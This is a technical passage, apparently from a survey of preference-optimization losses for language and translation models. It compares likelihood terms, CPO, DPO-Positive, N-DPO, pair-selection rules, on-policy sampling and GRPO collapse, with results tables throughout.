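The reward was GLEU, a score similar to BLEU but designed for single sentences. It is the smaller of the share of the output's word sequences that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's word sequences that occur in the output. The team subtracted the average reward of 15 sampled translations as a baseline. The likelihood term matters more than its weight of 0.017 suggests, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and only their distance from the average counts. If samples typically differ from the average by 0.1, the reward term counts about six times as much as the likelihood term.

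The team trained each model on likelihood until it stopped improving and then switched to the mixture:

| Test set | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|
| English–French, single models | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English–German, single models | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English–French, eight models combined | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English–German, eight models combined | 26.20 | 26.30 |

Human raters then scored 500 English–French translations from 0 to 6. The combined models averaged 4.46 before the reward stage and 4.44 after it, compared with 4.82 for human translations. The team left the reward stage out of its experiments on production data. It had added the likelihood term to stabilize training, but these results compare the mixture only with likelihood alone, so they cannot show whether the term made training more stable. Two years later, *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*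 (2018) still described the mixture as "assumed to further stabilize" training.

A better test came from Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*. They trained German–English models with a version of MRT that averages log-probabilities over tokens, as SimPO does, and combined it with likelihood training in three ways. The weighted mixture was

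$$L = 0.3\, L_{\text{likelihood}} + 0.7\, L_{\text{MRT}}$$

For each sentence, the constrained mixture applied the MRT update if the model's likelihood loss on the reference was no worse than a frozen baseline model's, and the likelihood update otherwise. A third version chose between the two updates at random.

| Training | Test BLEU |
|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 32.21 |
| MRT only | 32.45 |
| Weighted mixture | 32.85 |
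| Constrained mixture | 32.79 |
| Random choice | 32.61 |

Adding likelihood to MRT gained 0.40 points, more than MRT alone had gained over likelihood. Scores in closely related runs had a standard deviation of about 0.1, so this gain is probably real. The difference between the weighted and constrained mixtures could be chance. On much larger English–French data, the weighted mixture improved a strong model by 0.37 points. It also helped in summarization, where ROUGE-2 on validation data was 18.05 with the mixture and 17.34 with MRT alone. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018), a survey, reports that a mixed loss also made summaries more readable to people.

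Edunov and colleagues also saw something very close to likelihood displacement. When they included the reference translation among the MRT candidates, the model learned to give nearly every output a low probability while still scoring the reference slightly higher. The ranking was correct, but the model's own translations were ruined. They give no figures and do not say how far the reference's probability fell. Still, this observation of a translation model's behavior is much stronger evidence for a shared failure than the algebra of the objectives. They solved the problem by leaving the reference out of the candidates, so MRT used it only to score the model's own translations, and only the likelihood term directly raised the reference's probability.

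### What the added gradient does

For a preference loss with a likelihood term, the loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(u) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where $u$ is DPO's scaled margin. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ again be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let $a = \beta\,\sigma(-u)$ be the weight that the preference part gives the pair. One training step moves the parameters along $(a + \lambda)\, g_w - a\, g_l$. For a small step, the chosen response loses probability only if

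$$\langle g_w, g_l \rangle > \Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{a}\Big)\, \|g_w\|^2$$

Without the likelihood term, the bracket is 1. The term therefore raises the amount of overlap that a pair can have before its chosen response falls. But the overlap works in the other direction as well, and raising the chosen response also raises the rejected one. The earlier example with a chosen gradient of (2, 0) and a rejected gradient of (3, 1) shows both effects:

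| $\lambda / a$ | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Change in their difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 | +6 | +8 | −2 |

In this example, a likelihood term with a moderate weight stops the displacement but halves the improvement in ranking. With a large weight, the model learns to rank the rejected response above the chosen one. The two responses overlap unusually heavily here, and most pairs would allow a larger weight.

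The preference weight $a$ shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair, but $\lambda$ stays the same, so the likelihood term outweighs the preference term late in training. At each token, the likelihood term raises the correct token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is that token's probability. The factor $1 - p$ is 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, so the correction gets stronger as the chosen response becomes less probable, up to a fixed limit.

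### CPO: a likelihood term ten times stronger than the preference term

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO; Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) brought the mixture from translation into preference optimization. It derived the likelihood term from a constraint that keeps the model close to the distribution of chosen translations. The paper set the term's weight to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.1, so $a$ can never exceed 0.1. The likelihood term therefore always has at least ten times the preference term's weight in the gradient, which makes CPO closer to supervised fine-tuning with a small ranking correction than to DPO with a small likelihood term. By the formula, the overlap would have to exceed 11 times $\|g_w\|^2$ before the chosen translation lost probability.

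The correction still matters. The table shows average XCOMET scores for a 13-billion-parameter translation model. Every method used the same preference data.

| Training | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.74 | 92.76 |
| Likelihood on chosen translations | 88.40 | 92.54 |
| DPO | 86.58 | 92.25 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 89.05 | 93.53 |
| CPO | 89.11 | 94.05 |

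DPO alone made the model slightly worse at translating both into and out of English. For translation into English, likelihood training alone brought most of the improvement. For translation out of English, likelihood training alone also lowered the score, but combining the two raised it.

XCOMET was also used to help choose the training pairs, which could inflate these scores, but BLEURT scores rose by about one point in each direction, and BLEURT wasn't used to select the pairs. Four bilingual raters also compared 400 Chinese–English translations on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 to 5.16. This is a clearer human preference than Google's mixture achieved, but the raters saw only the starting model and CPO, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the likelihood term. The results show that the term made DPO useful for translation, but none of them measures the probability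 of the chosen translations, and preventing displacement is only one possible reason for the improvement.

CPO's chosen translations were also better than ordinary references. For each sentence, Xu and colleagues used two quality-estimation models to pick the best of a human reference, a GPT-4 translation and a translation from the starting model. The human reference was chosen only 17% to 27% of the time, depending on the language. A likelihood term trains the model to imitate the chosen translation, so this selection is part of the method's success.

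### Terms that act only when probability falls

Richard Pang and colleagues added a likelihood term to DPO for reasoning tasks in 2024. The term has the gradient derived above, and it suits reasoning because displacement in these tasks usually shifts probability to wrong answers.

DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed the same year, adds a penalty only if the chosen response has become less probable than it was under the reference model. The expression inside DPO's $\sigma$ becomes

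$$\beta\Big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -s_\theta(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

DPO-Positive's penalty is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as probable as it was at the start of training, and the gradient is then the same as DPO's. Once $s_\theta(y_w)$ is negative, the gradient on the chosen log-probability becomes $1 + \lambda$ times as large as the gradient on the rejected one. This resembles Edunov and colleagues' constrained mixture, which also took effect when the model's loss on the reference translation became worse than a frozen model's. The constrained mixture then dropped the ranking update for that sentence, but DPO-Positive keeps it, so the loss can still improve while the chosen response becomes less probable. With $\lambda = 5$, a fall of 1 in the chosen log-probability is cancelled out by a fall of 6 in the rejected log-probability, and any further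 fall in the latter improves the loss.

N-DPO preserves the pair's total instead of protecting the chosen response. Let $\bar\pi(y)$ be a response's probability per token, that is, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Im and colleagues add the penalty

$$\lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right)^2$$

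and also average DPO's log-ratios over tokens. Suppose the two responses start at 0.5 and 0.4 per token and fall to 0.4 and 0.2. The total has dropped from 0.9 to 0.6, so the penalty pushes both responses up. It divides the push in proportion to their current values, with weights of $0.54\lambda$ for the chosen response and $0.27\lambda$ for the rejected one. If the total rises above 0.9, the penalty pushes both down.

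The model can satisfy N-DPO by moving probability from the rejected response to the chosen one, and N-DPO does not push it to imitate the chosen text beyond that. The total for the two responses is not a true probability, because per-token values do not add up to one over all responses. Holding this total steady limits the drift at each token, but the probability outside the pair can still change.

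### What the terms cost in chat models

Im and colleagues compared these repairs on UltraFeedback. For each model, the table lists the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the change in average score on seven general benchmarks.

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7%, −2.8 | 21.7%, −3.3 | 9.0%, −1.6 |
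| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1%, +3.9 | 4.1%, +0.5 | 2.7%, −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2%, +0.8 | 15.9%, +1.4 | 4.4%, +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5%, −1.0 | 25.0%, +3.0 | 9.9%, +0.7 |

On Mistral, adding the likelihood term erased about two thirds of DPO's gain in win rate but improved benchmark scores. On Llama and OLMo, it lowered the win rate below its level before any preference training. DPO-Positive did less damage but did not raise the win rate on any of the three models. N-DPO improved on DPO in every column.

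The Llama result resembles the last row of the gradient example. After DPO with the likelihood term, the model's length-normalized implicit reward was higher for the chosen response in only 37.7% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 74.7% after ordinary DPO and 50% expected by chance. Training had apparently raised the per-token log-probability of the rejected responses more than that of the chosen ones.

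The quality of the chosen text may explain the low win rate. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may already have written better answers than many of the UltraFeedback responses it was trained to imitate. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the chosen translation was the best of three strong candidates, one of which came from the model itself. Berger and colleagues' likelihood training, which worked far better than IPO on Russian, used corrections by human editors.

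N-DPO's own designers reported its advantage, and they selected the settings for all methods on an earlier version of AlpacaEval. Part of the advantage could also come from averaging over tokens, but AlpacaEval results were worse when they kept the averaging and set the penalty to zero. Adding the same penalty to SimPO raised OLMo's length-controlled win rate from 5.2% to 8.7% but lowered its benchmark average by another four points. On Llama, the penalty improved benchmark scores and slightly lowered the win rate.

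### Repairs that hide a collapse

In a harder test, Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the driving responses for 1,512 steps, three times as long as the model took to collapse without any repair. They combined each repair with the per-token ranking loss and measured how much of the released probability went to a single token at the positions of rejected responses. In the last row, they also subtracted the common-mode offset from the hidden states of rejected responses and penalized its effect on token scores.

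| Repair | Released probability on one token | Degenerate samples |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term | 71% | 2% |
| N-DPO | 78% | 18% |
| DPO-Positive | 81% | 24% |
| Likelihood term and offset control | 20% | 6–12% |

Without a repair, 96% of samples had degenerated after 504 steps, so all three loss terms greatly reduced visible repetition. The likelihood term reduced it more than the version with offset control did. But in the first three runs, one rare token still absorbed most of the released probability, whereas with offset control the largest share went to an ordinary token.

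The likelihood term acts only on the tokens of chosen responses, so it does not discourage the rare token anywhere else. Li and colleagues found that the collapse could move to positions after the end of the desired answer, where a test that stops generating at the normal length would not detect it. By the end of training, the offset's largest increase to any token's score was 76 with the likelihood term and 95 with N-DPO, compared with less than 4 under offset control. Inside a normal answer, other changes to the hidden states presumably cancel most of this increase.

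If such a model always stops on time, a user might never notice the problem. The protection may also run out with more training. In OLMo-3 at six times the standard budget, the run with only a likelihood term ended with more than 80% of the released probability on one token, much like the run without any repair. None of the runs with offset control exceeded 45%. These are mostly single runs under a loss that pushes far harder than DPO, and a different weight might have helped N-DPO or DPO-Positive. These results refute the idea that maintaining the chosen response's probability is enough to prevent collapse, but they don't show that ordinary DPO needs offset control.

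### Why a reference model does so little

Although DPO is derived from an objective whose KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a constant for each response in the DPO loss, so its gradient is zero. It can only change how strongly a pair counts, by shifting the margin at which the pair is treated as well ranked.

With $\beta = 0.12$, the per-token loss practically stops pushing the two responses apart once the chosen one leads by about 42 nats per token. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 1 nat per token higher, adding that model to the loss lowers the stopping point to 41 nats. This is still far above the 17.5 nats by which "Conf", the token that took over on UltraFeedback, initially trailed the leading token. Accordingly, when Li and colleagues added a reference model to this loss, Llama-2 still collapsed on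 both datasets. At three times the standard budget on UltraFeedback, 99% of samples were degenerate, and a reward model preferred the trained model's answer in only 17% of cases.

Unlike DPO's loss, the KL penalty in RLHF is averaged over outputs that the current model generates, so a junk token reduces the reward as soon as the model produces it. DPO-Positive and N-DPO make more use of the reference model than DPO does, because they compare the likelihood of the chosen response, or the total for the pair, with its value under the reference model.

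The reference model may be unnecessary once the loss includes a likelihood term. In translation, CPO scored slightly higher than DPO with the same likelihood term (see the XCOMET table above) and needed half the memory.

### How much likelihood to add

The published likelihood weights are hard to compare because the effect of each depends on the scale of the loss it is added to. Google's weight of 0.017 was small enough that the reward still dominated training, if rewards varied as much as assumed above. In CPO, which uses a weight of 1, the likelihood term dominates. Copying a weight from one loss to another can easily turn a small correction into ordinary fine-tuning.

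Li and colleagues varied the weight while training Llama-2 on UltraFeedback, using lists of four responses and offset control. A reward model compared each trained model's answers with those of the base model, which ranked 60% of held-out pairs correctly.

| Weight of the likelihood term | Win rate | Held-out pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 66% |
| 1 | 65% | 63% |
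| 1, without offset control | 64% | 63% |

In these experiments, nearly all of the improvement in quality came from the likelihood term, and offset control without it produced poor text. Adding the term at a weight of 1 lost two thirds of the improvement in ranking accuracy, but ranking accuracy was a poor guide to quality here. Ordinary DPO, trained on pairs, had a win rate of 68% and ranked 63% of pairs correctly without a likelihood term. The term made an aggressive loss about as good as DPO, so these runs give no reason to expect it to improve DPO.

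The likelihood term used in translation therefore transfers best to tasks where the chosen response is worth copying, such as translation, document transcription or mathematics with checked solutions. In these tasks it counteracts displacement, and under aggressive losses it also reduces visible repetition. For general chat, a term like N-DPO's has produced better results so far, because it doesn't train the model to imitate text that may be worse than its own. Both kinds of term counteract the effects of harmful pairs but leave those pairs in the data. Razin and colleagues had more success in their refusal experiment by removing the pairs.

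## Choosing and refreshing the training pairs

A developer can remove the harmful pairs instead of changing the loss. Razin and colleagues ranked their refusal pairs by length-adjusted CHES score, which measures how much the model's representations of the two responses overlap. They then ran ordinary DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. This raised the refusal rate more than adding a likelihood term to DPO on the full data, which also stopped the rate from falling. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more.

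The refusal rate changed, so the tiny dataset did not protect the model simply by changing it less. Pairs of two refusals, or of two answers that comply, tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. A developer could therefore probably have made much of the same selection by dropping every pair whose responses have the same label. CHES is more useful for ordinary chat data, which has no such labels.

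PRO had the opposite trouble. Its worst pairs were those whose members differed too much.

### Runaway negatives in PRO

Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013), in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, hoped to cure PRO's short translations by tuning on long sentences, where the flaw in BLEU+1 matters less. They took the longer half of an Arabic–English tuning set. The result was a test BLEU of 44.6, compared with 47.5 for MERT and 47.8 for MIRA on the same sentences. The pairs that PRO had learned from showed what went wrong:

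| Round | Length of better translation | Length of worse translation | BLEU+1 of better | BLEU+1 of worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2 | 44.6 | 52.5 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 46.4 | 70.5 | 52.8 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 46.4 | 261.0 | 52.4 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 47.9 | 229.0 | 52.2 | 2.8 |

In the first round, the better translations were slightly longer than the worse ones, so PRO shifted the weights toward longer output. It overshot, and the system began to produce translations several times too long, which Nakov and colleagues called monsters. One of them was a string of names, a date and phrases about tourism income, though the source sentence was about closing ranks.

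Two features of PRO then kept the monsters in the training data. PRO accepts the 50 sampled pairs with the largest gaps in BLEU+1, and a monster paired with a decent translation has a larger gap than any ordinary pair. It also keeps every candidate from earlier rounds. Even a few monsters can account for all 50 accepted pairs. If a sentence has 2,000 candidates after two rounds and ten of them are monsters, a random pair has about a 1% chance of containing exactly one monster, so about 50 of the 5,000 sampled pairs do.

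PRO learns very little from such pairs, because length alone distinguishes a 46-word translation from a 261-word one. Its weights swung from round to round and settled on more or less random values. Refreshing the candidates normally protects PRO from bad translations that rise to the top of the ranking. Here the bad translations did enter the candidate list, but they then displaced all the other candidates.

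The evaluation score did not cause PRO's failure. MIRA still reached 47.6 with BLEU+1, while PRO fell to 21.4 with MIRA's score, BLEU with a running record. Fixing BLEU+1 raised PRO to only 45.7, and the monsters remained. Nakov and colleagues therefore changed how PRO selects pairs. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the lengths, which come from the last round of the worst run.

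| Rule for selecting pairs | Length of worse translation | BLEU, tuned on long sentences | BLEU, tuned on all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PRO | 229 | 44.70 | 47.80 |
| Length gap of at most 5 words | 47 | 48.09 | 47.73 |
| Length gap of at most 10 words | 49 | 47.99 | 47.80 |
| BLEU+1 gap of at most 10 points | 50 | 47.94 | 47.77 |
| No candidates beyond 2 standard deviations in BLEU+1 | 47 | 48.05 | 47.47 |
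| No candidates beyond 3 standard deviations in BLEU+1 | 168 | 47.12 | 47.53 |
| Random choice of 50 pairs | 49 | 47.87 | 47.59 |

Random choice works because it selects monsters only in proportion to how common they are, which is half a pair out of 50 in the example above. The loose outlier filter fails because a large number of monsters increases the standard deviation so much that they no longer count as outliers. Nakov and colleagues recommended the limit on length differences. With a limit of 5 words, the standard deviation between runs on long sentences also fell from 0.27 to 0.02.

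On the full tuning set, where monsters never dominated, none of these rules helped, and random choice lowered the score by 0.2 points. Large quality gaps are evidently useful as long as the worse translation is still a recognizable attempt. Long sentences alone don't make PRO fail, since Guzmán and colleagues later got better translations by tuning on them.

Standard DPO cannot enter this loop because it never adds new candidates. But running DPO in several rounds, pooling all the responses and always picking the pair with the widest reward gap would recreate both conditions that let monsters dominate.

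### Similarity, probability and quality

Advice on choosing pairs for DPO seems to conflict. Razin and colleagues warn against pairs that are too alike, while Ren and Sutherland warn against rejected responses that the model being trained would almost never write, because lowering their probability strengthens the squeezing effect. Responses from other models tend to differ more from the chosen response, but they are often ones that the model being trained would almost never write.

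The two warnings concern different quantities, and both appear in the expression that Razin and colleagues simplified to get CHES. The part of it that pulls the chosen response down is

$$\sum_{k,\,k'} \alpha_{k,k'}\,\big\langle h^w_k,\, h^l_{k'}\big\rangle, \qquad \alpha_{k,k'} = \big\langle \mathbf{1}(y^w_k) - p^w_k,\;\, \mathbf{1}(y^l_{k'}) - p^l_{k'} \big\rangle$$

where $h$ is the hidden embedding at a position, $p$ the model's distribution over next tokens there, and $\mathbf{1}(y)$ a vector with a one at the actual token. The inner product of embeddings measures similarity. The coefficient $\alpha$ compares two prediction errors. If the model gives a rejected token a probability of 0.95, the error is small and so is the effect on the chosen response. At a probability of 0.01 the error is nearly as large as it can be. CHES sets every $\alpha$ to 1 and so leaves this factor out.

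A rejected response therefore lowers the chosen response's probability most when it is both similar to the chosen response and unlikely under the model being trained. Either property alone may be fairly harmless. In the refusal experiment, pairs caused no displacement even though they all came from a varied set of other models. This is evidence against a rule that always excludes other models' responses. It does not refute Ren and Sutherland, because their squeezing effect does not require the responses to be similar and appears in how sharp the distribution becomes.

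Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, acted on the warning about unlikely responses without discarding any. They trained a model that describes images and answers questions about them. Their loss multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a weight:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, w\, s_\theta(y_l)\big), \qquad w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l) - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

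Here $\bar\ell(y_l)$ is the rejected response's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is a threshold, and $\tau$ sets how gradually the weight changes around it. With a threshold of −3 and $\tau = 1$, a rejected response averaging −1 per token has a weight of 0.88, and one averaging −6 has a weight of 0.05.

This has much the same effect as a likelihood term. If training treats $w$ as a constant, as Zhang and colleagues do in their derivation, the chosen response loses probability only when the overlap $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2/w$. At a weight of 0.05, this threshold is 20 times higher than under DPO, and the loss is close to plain likelihood training on the chosen response. The method also has the same drawback as a likelihood term when the chosen responses are mediocre.

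On MMBench, a set of questions about images, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 84.9% both before and after ordinary DPO. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 86.2%, and the weighted loss raised it to 89.6%. The weighted method also used mostly on-policy rejected responses and a gentler form of fine-tuning beforehand, so the difference cannot all be attributed to the weight, although Zhang and colleagues concluded from their ablations that it was the main cause.

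*Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* tested how close in quality the two translations in a pair can be. It had a model write 8, 16 or 32 translations of each sentence, ranked them by their agreement with one another, and tried several ways of pairing them. The scores below are BLEURT scores for Chinese–English, where the model started at about 60.

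| Pairs taken from the ranking | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 63.3 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Best and middle, middle and worst | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Every two neighbours | 62.5 | 62.4 | 60.4 |

With 32 candidates per sentence, neighbours in the ranking are nearly equal, and training on these pairs brought almost no improvement. Displacement could explain this, but so could noise, because the worse translation is often ranked first when scores differ only slightly. Pairing neighbours also yields 31 pairs per sentence instead of one or two, so the model trained for much longer.

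Pairing the best candidate with the worst did no harm here, although choosing extremes was disastrous in PRO. The candidate pools probably explain the difference. The worst of 32 translations just written by a competent model is usually still a translation, whereas PRO searched thousands of candidates, including the output of its own failed rounds.

The rule that best fits this evidence is that the rejected response should be one the current model might plausibly write, and should be clearly worse for a reason other than its length. Limiting the difference in length between the two responses is easy and helps with the second condition. It removes PRO's monsters and many high-CHES pairs, whose rejected responses tend to be longer. To test the rule, a developer could sort a public dataset by CHES and by the probability of the rejected response, then train a model on each of the four combinations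 of high and low values.

### Fresh samples and hallucination

The easiest way to get plausible rejected responses is to sample them from the model during training, as MRT and REINFORCE do. Training a model on its own output should also reduce its exposure bias, which should matter most on unfamiliar text, where the model often makes mistakes.

In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich trained a German–English model on medical text and tested it on computing manuals, laws, subtitles and the Koran. They continued training it with MRT on the medical text, using four fresh candidates per sentence. Two native German speakers judged 500 translations from each system on the unfamiliar text. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, the model trained only by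 likelihood translated a verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines."

| Training | Hallucinations on unfamiliar text | BLEU on unfamiliar text | BLEU on medical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 35% | 9.7 | 58.3 |
| Likelihood, then MRT | 29% | 10.2 | 58.4 |
| Likelihood with label smoothing | 33% | 11.2 | 58.9 |
| The same, then MRT | 26% | 12.0 | 58.8 |

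Label smoothing, which reduces a model's overconfidence, raised BLEU but barely changed the share of hallucinations. Minimum risk training (MRT) reduced that share by about a fifth. MRT did not improve BLEU on medical text, the familiar domain, so someone who tested only there would have missed the benefit.

Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities of words in the references with those of words in "distractors", random medical sentences of the same length. After the first few words, the likelihood-trained model gave both about the same probability. If it started on the wrong sentence, the later words would therefore do little to make that sentence less probable than the reference. MRT raised the probability of later words in both, but more in the references.

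Wang and Sennrich left the references out of the MRT candidates, so training never raised their probability directly. The references still became more probable, so by this measure MRT did not cause likelihood displacement in this model. However, the measure is an average over word probabilities, which could rise even if a few words became much less probable.

If hallucination is linked to exposure bias, MRT should also help when the beam is wider, because a hallucination that stays in the beam past the first few words can then outscore a good translation. Widening the beam from 4 to 50 lowered the label-smoothed model's score by 1.8 BLEU points before MRT and by 1.1 after it. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found the same tendency with a single sample per sentence, though they did not count hallucinations. None of these experiments compared MRT on fresh candidates with MRT on a fixed set. They show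 that sequence-level training helped, plausibly because it exposed the model to its own output.

### DPO on a translation model's own candidates

In the minimum Bayes risk experiments, the model itself generated every candidate, but only once, before training. This did not prevent repetition. The table shows results for one of the models on Chinese–English with different values of $\beta$. The candidates were ranked by BLEURT score.

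| β | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.4 | 60.3 | 77.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 64.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 64.0 | 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 16.4 | 63.3 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 17.6 | 61.8 | 77.9 |

At small values of $\beta$, translations became repetitive, and BLEU and COMET fell heavily while BLEURT, the metric being optimized, rose. BLEURT has also rewarded degenerate text in MRT, so the problem may come from the metric as much as from the loss. A value of 0.1, which is common for chat models, would have ruined the translations here while raising the optimized score. The ranking also has to be informative about translation quality. For one French–English model, choosing the candidate that agreed best with the others hardly improved translations, and DPO on those rankings lowered COMET from 86.6 to 83.4.

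Uhlig, Wübker and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, refreshed the candidates as well. Their method repeats the following steps five times:

1. The current model writes 64 sampled translations for each of 8,000 English sentences, plus the one that greedy decoding gives.
2. A quality-estimation model scores them all.
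3. The best translation becomes the chosen one. The rejected one is a random pick from those that score at least slightly lower.
4. DPO trains on these pairs for eight epochs, and the next round starts from new sentences and new translations.

This avoids both features that got PRO stuck, because the rejected translation is a random candidate instead of the worst one, and each round discards the old pairs.

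Uhlig and colleagues trained a model that translates English into 30 languages, using training pairs in only five of them. Three neural quality scores rose for all 30 languages, and BLEU rose for all except Hindi. Output that was repetitive, much too long or much too short would normally have lowered BLEU, so such output was probably not widespread. Professional translators also marked errors in 100 sentences each for Japanese and Lithuanian, which were not among the five. The weighted error score per sentence fell from 6.3 to 5.2 for Japanese and from 6.4 to 5.0 for Lithuanian, and both differences were statistically significant.

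A comparison run trained only on the best translation, without lowering the probability of worse ones. It did worse, mainly because translation into French, Japanese, Korean and Chinese broke down badly. A check of the Chinese training pairs found no reversed labels, so the breakdown remains unexplained. The result still shows that lowering the probability of rejected translations can be useful, and that leaving this out is not automatically safer.

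Uhlig and colleagues also applied the method to the 13-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues had used to develop CPO. CPO's fixed pairs include translations by GPT-4 and by humans. Both methods used the same source sentences, and the scores are averages over translation from English into five languages.

| Training | BLEURT | COMET | CometKiwi | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.1 | 86.4 | 81.9 | 29.9 |
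| CPO on fixed pairs | 75.2 | 87.3 | 82.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO on fresh samples | 74.9 | 87.1 | 83.0 | 29.0 |

The neural scores are nearly equal, but CPO lost 4.4 BLEU points, while DPO on fresh samples lost only 0.9. One likely reason is that CPO's likelihood term teaches the model GPT-4's phrasing, which can differ from the reference without being worse. This comparison is the closest in translation between fixed pairs from mixed sources and pairs from the model itself, but it does not isolate the effect of fresh samples because the losses also differ. Ren and Sutherland cite earlier work in which on-policy DPO often beat off-policy DPO, and they attribute the advantage to the higher probability of the rejected responses.

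Seemingly good text still lost probability when training used fresh samples. Uhlig and colleagues measured the perplexity of a separate English–German model, which rises as text becomes less probable, on a million translations from the model's original training data. The mean rose from 7.2 to 9.4 while quality scores improved. They interpret this as the model moving away from flawed data, because human auditors had found that 15% of the sentence pairs in one large web collection, and 32% in another, did not match in meaning. If they are right, most of this loss was harmless. A few very improbable sentences can also raise the mean perplexity.

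Fresh samples do not control length either. In Liu and colleagues' three rounds of DPO on chat, answers kept getting longer without a length penalty, even though the latest model had written the pairs for the later rounds. New samples let the judge compare the model's current outputs, but they can correct the drift toward longer answers only if the judge ranks those answers lower.

### Displacement with fresh samples in GRPO

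Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) tests the limits of fresh sampling. It is a reinforcement learning method that developers use widely to train models on mathematics and on the use of tools. The model answers each question several times, an automatic check gives each answer a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

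where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the others. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

GRPO's gradient is very close to MRT's. With MRT's usual $\alpha$ of 0.005, every candidate has nearly the same weight $Q$, so MRT's gradient is close to a plain average of $(r - \bar r)\,\nabla \log P$. On fresh samples, GRPO's gradient differs from this average mainly in the division by $s$ and in how it accounts for length. Evidence about GRPO is therefore also evidence about what MRT could do under other conditions.

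Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, gave three small models a single GRPO update on one question at a time, resetting the model between questions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition mathematics, the update made correct answers less likely for a substantial share of the questions. With two Qwen models, the likelihood of many correct answers rose very little. They call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement, a broader term than likelihood displacement because it includes small gains.

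When Deng and colleagues stopped GRPO from lowering the probability of wrong answers, the probability of correct answers usually rose far more. The questions with the smallest gains had wrong answers that were almost right. One such answer listed the primes below 30 correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight odd primes instead of nine. GRPO lowered the probability of every token in that answer, including the correct steps that also appear in right answers.

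The answers in these pairs are plausible, since the model has just written both, but they are not clearly different. Fresh sampling makes this problem more likely because a model's answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs were also too similar.

Dropping the wrong answers altogether lowered a mathematics model's average score on five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty only on the tokens in wrong answers that would most lower the probability of correct answers. They identified these tokens with a measure that uses the same embeddings and prediction errors as the expression above. The probability of correct answers then rose more on every question they examined, but the average benchmark score rose only to 41.9%. Solving one more problem on a 30-question test accounts for most of that gain. Gains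 in the other four settings ranged from about 1 to 2.4 points.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) describes another way GRPO's objective can improve without the model improving. The objective uses the ratio of each answer's probability to its probability under a slightly older copy of the model, and clips that ratio. The gap in this ratio between right and wrong answers can widen without the model becoming more likely to generate right answers ahead of wrong ones. Meng and colleagues raised the same objection to DPO's comparison with a reference model.

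The consequences were much worse for models that learn to use a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen models, with three or seven billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Under ordinary GRPO, all four collapsed within 300 steps. In the run they analysed most closely, the probability of correct responses was flat at first, then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while rewards kept rising. The probability then fell sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward went to zero. Late in the training of one three-billion-parameter model, a single update made the correct responses less likely on more than half of the questions tested.

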